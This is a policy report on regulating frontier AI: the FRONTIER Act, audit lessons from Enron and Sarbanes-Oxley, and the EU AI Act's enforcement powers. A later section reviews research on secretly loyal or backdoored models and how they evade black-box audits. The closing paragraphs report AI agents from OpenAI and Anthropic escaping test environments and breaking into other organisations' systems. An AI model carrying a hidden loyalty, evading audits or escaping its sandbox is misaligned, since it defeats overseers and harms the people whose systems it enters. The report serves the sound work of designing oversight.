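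Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary version. Government-authorised private bodies would certify developers that chose to take part, which would protect them from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. The FRONTIER Act is closer to Hadfield's scheme, because it makes verification compulsory for the largest companies. It gives legal protection to the verifier, but not to the developer, even one that passes.

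Fathom, the organisation that promoted the IVO study in Virginia, praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers instead of writing one testing method into law. But competition works only if there are enough good verifiers to choose from. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected to a federal plan from OpenAI because its audits and risk evaluations relied on methods that did not yet exist. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* treats the field's immaturity as a reason to support IVOs. It points out that the best independent testers are a few small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate, and predicts that a guaranteed market would attract money and talent to the field.

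Both arguments have merit, and the bill partly accounts for them. The duty to hire an IVO would begin one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client, and Congress would receive a yearly report on the market. But if no applicant ever qualified, the adequacy check would never begin, and the Under Secretary might feel pressure to license an applicant that was not ready.

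The new office may also struggle. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill defines the Under Secretary's post but has no section setting up an office. The June draft had given the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing body in the Commerce Department. That draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with a current budget of $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It also allowed higher pay for technical experts. The July bill's registration fees cover only the cost of registering developers. The lack of money is a serious weakness because the office must judge every IVO's methods within months and will need experts whom AI companies pay extremely well.

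### A computing threshold that can only rise

The Under Secretary may raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but may not lower them. When setting them, the official must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. Such advances are a good reason to lower the computing threshold over time, but under the July text only Congress could do so.

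Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If the bill's method of counting gives the same result, those models would not legally be frontier models. Anthropic would not have to cover them in its framework or publish reports on them, and the Secretary generally could not suspend them.

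The consequences are larger for a company that never crosses the computing threshold. The large and very large tiers apply only to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model above that threshold. If Cedar had kept every model just below it, the company would owe no duties, despite spending $60 billion.

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should regulate companies rather than models, using a trigger such as a company's spending on AI research and development. Training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, particularly now that developers improve models in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer before answering. A company's spending changes more slowly and is harder to adjust to avoid regulation.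 Many of the dangers also come from the company's conduct, including its security and its use of unreleased models, which a rule about one finished model may miss.

This argument applies particularly well to the concentration of power. An executive who misuses internal AI systems might use several models, none of which is alarming alone, so a regulator would need to look at who controls them all. The main objection is that a spending test can miss a small group that makes something dangerous cheaply, perhaps by modifying a model that another company has released. A law could address this by covering any company that passes either the spending test or the computing test. The FRONTIER Act still uses computing power to determine whether a developer has any duties, and uses spending only to determine how heavy those duties are.

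A draft Senate bill from July 2026 defines a frontier model by its capabilities, with no numerical threshold (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). The definition covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public safety. It would therefore include an efficient model that falls below a computing threshold. However, a developer may not know that the law applies until the model has been tested, and a company has less reason to test the more it has to hide. Spending is easier to prove in court than capability, so it is probably the better trigger for basic duties, with capability tests reserved for restrictions on particular models.

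### What the bill would do about concentrated power

The IVO is the part of the bill most likely to detect an abuse of power inside a developer. It can ask for unredacted records and interview staff, and its remit includes governance and internal use. Suppose Cedar's chief executive orders engineers to train a secret loyalty into a model. An IVO that asks who approved each training run, and who can use the model without safeguards, might well find out.

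But the bill does not require the IVO to look for secret loyalties. The IVO assesses whether the company handles catastrophic risk acceptably, and the bill's definition of that risk, like the states' definitions, does not mention the abuse of power. A secretly loyal model could therefore fall outside the assessment. It could also be missing from the incident reports, because the chief executive authorised the change.

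The bill's exclusion for lawful federal activity would not protect a government that used a model to suppress opponents illegally, but officials rarely concede that their actions are illegal. An IVO would have to decide whether to contradict them, and its licence would come from an official whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints.

An administration could use emergency orders to gain power. The Secretary can restrict a model's use by particular people or for particular purposes, and courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on a constitutional claim. A hostile administration could therefore keep a company from using its own model for up to 45 days, and the company's only hearing in that time would be before the department that issued the order.

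The bill contains some protection against this. The Secretary must justify the order at that hearing and send Congress a copy within three days of issuing it. A second provisional order requires materially different facts. Most importantly, no federal official, including the president, may restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through these orders. This limits executive power, though a president could try to avoid the limit by giving another reason for the restriction.

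The July bill would help whistleblowers less than the June draft, which barred frontier companies from retaliating against them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong critique, calls that section the draft's best-thought-out provision and points out that the July bill contains none of it. Employees could report an incident through the channel open to the public, but the bill would not protect their jobs. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers have no avenue for reporting violations. The public channel covers only incidents, so employees would have no obvious way to report a violation that has not yet caused one.

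This is the most damaging omission for limiting concentrated power, because a scheme among a few executives may produce no incident to report. It would be easy to fix, since the sponsors have already written the missing section.

### Whether federal law should displace state law

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has caused more argument than anything else in the bill. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. The narrower July version would stop them from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws.

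The July bill, however, dropped the three-year limit, so the narrower ban would be permanent. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets. The word "new" might let those states argue that the duties they already impose survive, but the sponsors clearly did not intend that. California's protection for whistleblowers is more likely to survive, because it is not one of the three areas.

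The ban also applies to developers of every size, including those the federal duties don't cover. So no state could require an audit of Alder's safety practices, even though the federal government would not require one.

In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan called for a clear national framework that protects people and supports innovation. Companies dislike following different rules in each state. In response to fears of weak federal enforcement, Trahan's office points out that state attorneys general could enforce the national standard, so one inactive agency could not leave it unenforced. A national rule would also protect people in the 47 states that have no such law.

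Opposition came from the left and the right. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the June draft a "disastrous proposal", according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward*, and objected that it would replace state protections with federal standards that did not yet exist. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

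Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judged the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because of its sweeping preemption (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). According to a release on Capitol Releases, he later called the revised July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", while noting remaining flaws.

Recent state laws support the case against a permanent ban. Illinois could add the audit that California had dropped, but the July bill would stop any state from making the next improvement. A single national standard is simpler, but the case for it would be stronger if Congress had shown that it could update its rules as quickly as the technology changes.

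### The autumn revisions and their rivals

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The update addresses several weaknesses of the July version. Developers would be assigned an evaluator instead of choosing one, and the evaluator would have guaranteed access. The government could issue corrective orders to an inadequate company before the danger became imminent. Federal rules would become a minimum, and states could require more.

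These changes make the bill considerably stronger. A verifier that does not depend on the developer for its next contract has less reason to be lenient, although whoever assigns verifiers gains influence over the result. The floor also removes the strongest objection to the July version, but it does not give companies the uniform rules they wanted.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports and would let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs, a California Democrat, argued that no industry should police itself and called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy,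 a Utah Republican, supported it partly because it left room for her state's own safeguards, which suggests that leaving states free to act can attract Republicans as well as Democrats. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text.

In the Senate, Warner's bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. The senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee has also released a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Lawsuits would give victims some control over enforcement, but only after the harm, and few people could prove that a hidden loyalty had injured them.

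Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. Under this bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording.

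The requirement to go to court first is easier to defend than the rest of Anthropic's draft. It would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked, a danger the July bill only partly addresses. But it would also delay action when a model really is dangerous. A short emergency order followed within days by a hearing before a judge would limit both risks. Removing the licence is harder to defend, because the government would have no licence to revoke when an evaluator did poor work.

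Congress has moved slowly. In September, Trahan and Beyer urged House leaders to act immediately (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The next day, Saxena reported that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

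## Company audits after Enron and what an AI audit would need

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, AI companies would choose and pay the outsiders who assess them. Publicly traded American companies have chosen and paid their own auditors since the 1930s, when the law first required them to publish audited accounts. This arrangement failed badly at Enron, an energy trading company, and Congress overhauled it in 2002.

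### How Enron's auditor came to depend on its client

Enron reported rising profits in the late 1990s, partly through deals with partnerships run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, or his associates. The partnerships kept debts and losses out of Enron's accounts. In November 2001 the company admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by about $586 million, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month.

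Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the company's accounts every year. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other services. It had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so its staff were partly checking their colleagues' work. A committee of Enron's board, chaired by William Powers, reported in 2002 that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on some of the partnerships and then audited the results.

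The two companies were close in other ways. Andersen's staff had offices in Enron's building, and Enron hired a number of them. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's own accounting experts, objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen stopped him from advising on the account. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed dropping Enron as a client, but kept it after noting that its fees might reach $100 million a year. The people who could have objected had good reasons to avoid a quarrel, so no bribery was needed.

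### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by 99 votes to 0 in the Senate and 423 to 3 in the House, and President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July 2002. Until then the accounting profession had largely policed itself. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register audit firms, set standards, inspect their work and punish them. The board inspects firms annually if they have more than 100 public clients and at least every three years otherwise. Public companies fund it through a compulsory levy, and only two of its five members may be accountants.

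Other provisions limit the ties between auditor and client. An auditor may no longer keep a client's books, design its financial software or run its internal audit. The partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years. A committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, hires the auditor and sets its fee. An audit firm generally has to wait a year before auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief came from the firm's audit team.

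The act also requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify each financial report. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million.

### Whether audits improved

The board's inspectors re-examine a sample of each firm's audits. According to the board's staff reports, auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 29% of the audits reviewed in 2020. That share rose to 46% in 2023 and fell to 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, it was 20% in 2024. These are poor results for a system more than 20 years old. However, the inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, and an opinion based on too little evidence can still be correct.

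Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found better evidence that inspection works by comparing foreign auditors whose governments let the American board inspect them with those whose governments refused. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls.

*SOX after Ten Years* (2014), by John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan, reviewed more than 120 papers. It found that financial reporting appeared to have improved, but that research linking the improvement to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was weak. Coates and Srinivasan could not say whether the act's benefits exceeded its costs.

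The costs fell hardest on small companies. The Government Accountability Office found in 2006 that the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while the largest paid $0.13. Much of the expense came from a rule requiring outside auditors to also examine a company's internal financial controls. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares from that rule. Small audit firms suffered too. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 that left the market between 2001 and 2008, and found that the firms that left tended to do worse work than those that stayed.

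Inspection also gave audit firms a new reason to cheat. KPMG, one of the four largest, hired former employees of the board and used leaked information about which of its audits the board would inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

### Which of these rules suit AI companies

The cost to small companies is a much weaker objection to AI audits than to financial audits. An extensive AI audit might cost $1 million, which is very little for any company large enough to need one under the FRONTIER Act. A shortage of auditors is the greater danger, since there are already very few good AI auditors.

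A public board would suit AI well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government approval of its standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Licensing like that proposed in the FRONTIER Act would do part of this job. Because there are only a handful of developers, an AI board could re-examine every audit instead of a sample. But it would need inspectors at least as skilled as the auditors, and KPMG's conduct suggests that it should limit how soon inspectors can join the firms they inspect.

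The ban on selling other services also carries over, but it needs an addition because AI auditors increasingly use AI models in their work. An auditor who uses the company's own model to search for secret loyalties may be asking a disloyal system to report on itself, which is worse than Andersen's checking Enron's internal audits. A statute could require the auditor to use a rival developer's models for that search, much as Davidson suggested.

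Rotating audit partners every five years would suit AI audits poorly. Five years covers several generations of models, so a partner could grow close to a developer over the whole period that matters. A much shorter term would waste scarce expertise, because an auditor may need months to learn how a company trains its models. Two audit teams with overlapping terms would be a reasonable compromise.

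Personal certification may be the most useful device against a power grab, and it needs no new science. The law could require a chief executive to certify every year that the company has not trained a secret loyalty into any model, and that its list of everyone with access to models without safeguards is complete. Executives who sign such statements commonly ask their subordinates to sign similar ones first, so a false certificate would require several people to lie or ignore wrongdoing. The threat of prison has limits, however. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged with false certification, was acquitted in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Prosecution also may not deter someone who expects to control the government.

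AI audits differ most from financial audits in what the auditor has to work with. Financial auditors follow detailed standards, examine books that record every transaction twice, and can ask a bank to confirm a balance. AI auditors have few equivalents. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to build, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* notes that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

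Legislators could fix the lack of records sooner than the lack of standards. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen. A law could require developers to log each training run, including who approved it, what data it used and how much computing power it took. If a developer rents its computers, the cloud provider could confirm the amount of computing power, much as a bank confirms a company's balance to an auditor.

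Even an accurate audit covers only what the law requires the auditor to assess. KPMG approved Silicon Valley Bank's accounts two weeks before the bank collapsed in March 2023, but its opinion covered the accounts, not whether the bank was safe. A compliance audit of an AI company has the same limitation.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much confidence each audit deserves. They propose four levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust what the company says.

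| | Level 1: limited | Level 2: moderate | Level 3: high | Level 4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to models | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off | Some access to internals, training logs and data | Full access to all models and training data | Full access, plus tamper-evident logs across the hardware |
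| Access to the company | Selected documents and key staff | Decision records and staff in several departments | Any process, decision or relevant employee | The same, plus unannounced inspections |
| What it could miss | Any deliberate concealment | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Entirely new methods of evasion |
| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
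| When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assume that heavy investment will begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

That recommendation is sensible for ordinary negligence but inadequate for a secret loyalty. A level 2 audit assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. A chief executive who had ordered a secret loyalty would be deceiving people, so the auditor would need at least level 3. The proposal also leaves out broad social and economic changes caused by AI, and its list of risks does not mention the concentration of power. It does cover sabotage of models, which an auditor could read as including a secret loyalty, but a statute should explicitly include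 it.

The strongest part of Brundage and colleagues' proposal is that auditors should assess the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. A developer has many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examined only the best-known model could correctly find it safe and miss a riskier one. An auditor looking for abuse of power would also need to examine the whole company.

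### How much access an auditor needs

Companies resist giving auditors deep access because it could expose trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether more data or computing power could make up for limited access. They simulated three audits, each using a small neural network as the auditor and training it on examples with known answers. They varied how many of the audited model's internal layers the auditor network could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor network was.

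The auditor's main needs depended on the task. To measure whether a model treated two groups differently, the auditor mostly needed more queries and a larger network, and seeing inside the model helped little. The second task was to detect a developer who secretly replaced a model's real answer with its answer to another question. An auditor who saw only the model's final predictions did no better than chance at this, however many queries it made.

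The third task was to detect lies told by four language models, scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Access to the internal layer closest to the output raised the auditor's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with that one layer and 100 examples scored 0.92, while an auditor with 3,000 examples and no internal access scored 0.90. A company might therefore be able to give an auditor most of what this task requires and still protect most of its secrets.

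But the results depended heavily on whether the auditor had practised on the same kind of lie it was tested on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds to 0.67 on new ones, and for some kinds more access lowered the score. A real auditor looking for a secret loyalty would have no labelled examples to learn from. The first two simulations also used tiny models, and none of the three gave the auditor training data, company documents or interviews. The study is a good argument against writing a single level of model access into law for every audit, but it doesn't show how much access an auditor would need to expose a secret loyalty.

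### Whether an auditor could find a secret loyalty

The best-known test of this kind is a blind experiment by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They gave a model the hidden objective of doing whatever it predicted the automated graders used in AI training would score highly, whether or not users wanted it. For example, it predicted that graders would favor chocolate in recipes, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal this objective.

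Four teams who did not know the objective then had three days to investigate. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, questioning the model in unusual ways and examining its internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model queries, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

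The result is encouraging, but it came from a single model, and only one team had restricted access, so its failure may be due to that team's skill or luck rather than the restriction. The hidden objective also affected many ordinary answers, and the training data contained documents describing it, both clues that an executive hiding a loyalty in a model would try not to leave.

Later experiments give less reason for confidence. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. On the hardest group of models,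 the average success rate across tools was 22%. The agent was a small model from 2025, so a stronger one would probably do better.

Tools for examining a model's internals helped less than the best prompting tools. Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, or followed a false lead and stopped exploring. Access to a model is of little use to an auditor who can't interpret the evidence.

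*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tests something closer to the danger Forethought describes. Its test models favoured a particular politician, but only in rare conversations. Auditors who could only query the models failed with all five standard techniques unless they knew which politician the model favoured. Even then, most attempts failed, and the best technique worked 17% of the time on one model. Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated a sample of 100 conversations from each data set, and those it rated most suspicious included planted examples even when these made up only about 3% of the data. Someone more careful might disguise the data. The study did not test methods that examine the model's internal workings.

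An auditor could also test possible beneficiaries one at a time. The study suggests about 20 conversations for each combination of beneficiary and possible triggering situation, so testing 20 beneficiaries in 200 situations would take about 80,000 conversations. Even then, the auditor could have left out the actual trigger.

Auditors may therefore learn more by investigating people than by questioning models. In a 2024 study of workplace fraud, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that tips had exposed 43% of cases and outside auditors 3%. Most of those cases were thefts by employees, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an AI auditor should be able to interview staff privately and follow up what they report. Deep access also helps with other problems. In October 2026, METR reported that outside reviewers with such access had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of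 its own AI agents.

On this evidence, an auditor with several months and access to training data and company records could plausibly find a secret loyalty that was clumsily built into a model, but a skilfully built one might well escape any audit now available. A clean audit report should therefore never be the only condition for putting a model in charge of weapons or government systems.

### Who chooses, pays and publishes

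Voluntary audits of AI companies have many of the weaknesses that Congress tried to remove from financial audits. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. The evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and can speak to staff directly, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

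Anthropic will pay for the work itself. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. This conflict is milder than Arthur Andersen's, because Accenture buys from Anthropic, whereas Andersen sold services to Enron. Still, Accenture earns money by helping clients adopt AI, so it would be reluctant to announce that its supplier's models are unsafe. Accenture began as Andersen's consulting business but broke away before Enron collapsed.

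A levy like the one that funds the PCAOB would end developers' direct payments to their auditors. Developers could contribute in proportion to their spending, and a public board could assign the auditors, as the government would under the November revision of the FRONTIER Act. But the body that assigns them might not be independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's supposedly independent AI standards centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The choice of evaluators is also already political. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) notes that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI catastrophe. A lottery among licensed auditors would give both companies and officials less influence over the choice,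 if there were enough qualified auditors.

Companies also disagree with evaluators about publication. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026), both companies nonetheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person who knew of past dealings told Reuters that the details a company most wants to protect can be the ones that show how risky a model is.

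According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic leaves publication decisions to evaluators it already knows, but reserves a right of approval over reports by newcomers until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI said it was not seeking a veto over entire reports. Its usual practice is to cut confidential details, and evaluators can disclose that the cuts were substantial.

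Two proposed safeguards for trade secrets could weaken the audits. One would have company staff watch the evaluators at work, which would discourage employees from speaking frankly. The other would limit evaluators to one developer at a time. If that limit covered audit firms as well as individual evaluators, each firm would depend on a single client for its frontier AI work and would be even more exposed to pressure from its client than Andersen was.

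METR's first investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows how much a company can limit a voluntary review. Goyal and colleagues describe it as the only outside investigation of the incident. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident because the law's definition of a critical safety incident was too narrow.

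A statute could settle most of this without exposing genuine secrets. The auditor would set the questions and send the full report to the regulator. The company could ask to remove specific trade secrets from the public version, and the regulator would decide any dispute. The public version would state what kind of information was removed, so readers could tell a clean report from a heavily edited one.

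## The European Union's AI Act and its power to inspect developers

METR investigated OpenAI for six days, on terms that OpenAI accepted. In the European Union, by contrast, a public regulator can demand access to a developer's models and fine a company that refuses. This power comes from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but one chapter covers general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces that chapter through its AI Office. Developers have had to comply with the chapter since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press.

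### Which models the Act covers

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly meaning those whose advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. A developer can contest this by arguing that its model's characteristics make it an exception, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Commission can also designate other models, and a Commission guide lists criteria such as performance in evaluations, number of users and access to tools.

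These rules avoid two weaknesses of the July FRONTIER Act. The Commission can lower its computing threshold as well as raise it. The AI Act also has no revenue test, so Alder, the hypothetical company with heavy spending and almost no sales, would have the same duties as its largest rivals if it offered its model in Europe.

SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) reproduces the main duties. A developer must:

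- evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission approved in 2025, fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, according to the text of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, from the European Commission, reports that most of the relevant developers have signed.

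A signatory writes a safety framework, much as in California, and sends the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. It must report a death within ten days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, even if the breach hurts nobody. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that the model report must also describe how the company has used the model internally, including to develop other models. None of the American state laws requires this much, though the AI Office may receive the information only after months of internal use.

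### Concentration of power in the Code of Practice

The Code mentions concentration of power, but only as an example. Its chapter on safety and security has an appendix with two lists of risks. One list, Appendix 1.4, names four risks that every signatory must assess for every covered model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- help with cyberattacks;
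- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Concentration of power is in the other list, Appendix 1.1, which sets out five broad types of risk (to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and gives examples. Signatories must use these types to list the risks their model could pose, then decide which are systemic. Only systemic risks need a full assessment. So a signatory has to consider concentration of power, but it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind and never run a test.

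A company that applied the criteria honestly would find this conclusion hard to defend. The Code asks signatories to consider whether a few people could cause the harm and whether it would be difficult to reverse, and a successful power grab meets both criteria. But the person who signs off on the analysis may be the person who poses the risk. The AI Office could challenge a weak analysis, but there is little sign that it treats the matter as a priority. The Commission announced its new powers in a press release, reposted as 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, and gave the four compulsory risks and threats to fundamental rights as its examples.

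The compulsory risks cover part of the danger. A model that quietly favours its maker's chief executive when advising ministers would probably fall outside the American definitions of catastrophic risk, but it fits the Code's description of harmful manipulation fairly well. A secret loyalty that took another form, such as helping an executive take over a company's computer systems, might not fit any of the four compulsory risks. It is not a loss of control, because one person would have a great deal of control. Moving concentration of power to the compulsory list would close this gap without amending the Act.

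The Act also excludes AI systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore does not cover an army's purchase of loyal robots, one of the main routes to a coup that Forethought describes.

### How the Commission enforces the rules

The AI Office prefers to start with talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues and describes as its "first tool of choice". If they fail, *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the Act give the Commission formal powers.

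The AI Office can begin by requesting information from a company. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and a company that sends a false or incomplete answer risks a fine. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts.

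The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission strong powers of access. The Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off any logging of the inspectors' activity, since the logs might reveal what the inspectors suspect. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

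If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. In urgent cases, if the Commission finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, including a ban on release, before it opens proceedings.

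Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For Cedar, the hypothetical developer with revenue of about $10 billion a year, the maximum would be about $300 million. Daily fines under the July FRONTIER Act would take 300 days to reach that amount.

The Commission can impose a fine only for an intentional or negligent failure. It must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These safeguards give a company good protection against a vindictive regulator, and better protection than it would have against a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act.

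Withdrawal is a limited remedy because it removes a model from the European market but does not stop the developer from running it in California. An executive who wanted the model mainly for internal use might accept the loss of European sales. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could also suspend internal use, and violating one could lead to prison, whereas the AI Act's fines for these models apply only to the company.

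### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns AI agents, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, that escaped test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI notified the EU under the Act that its agent had breached Hugging Face, according to a headline linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. California's law had not required OpenAI to report the breach.

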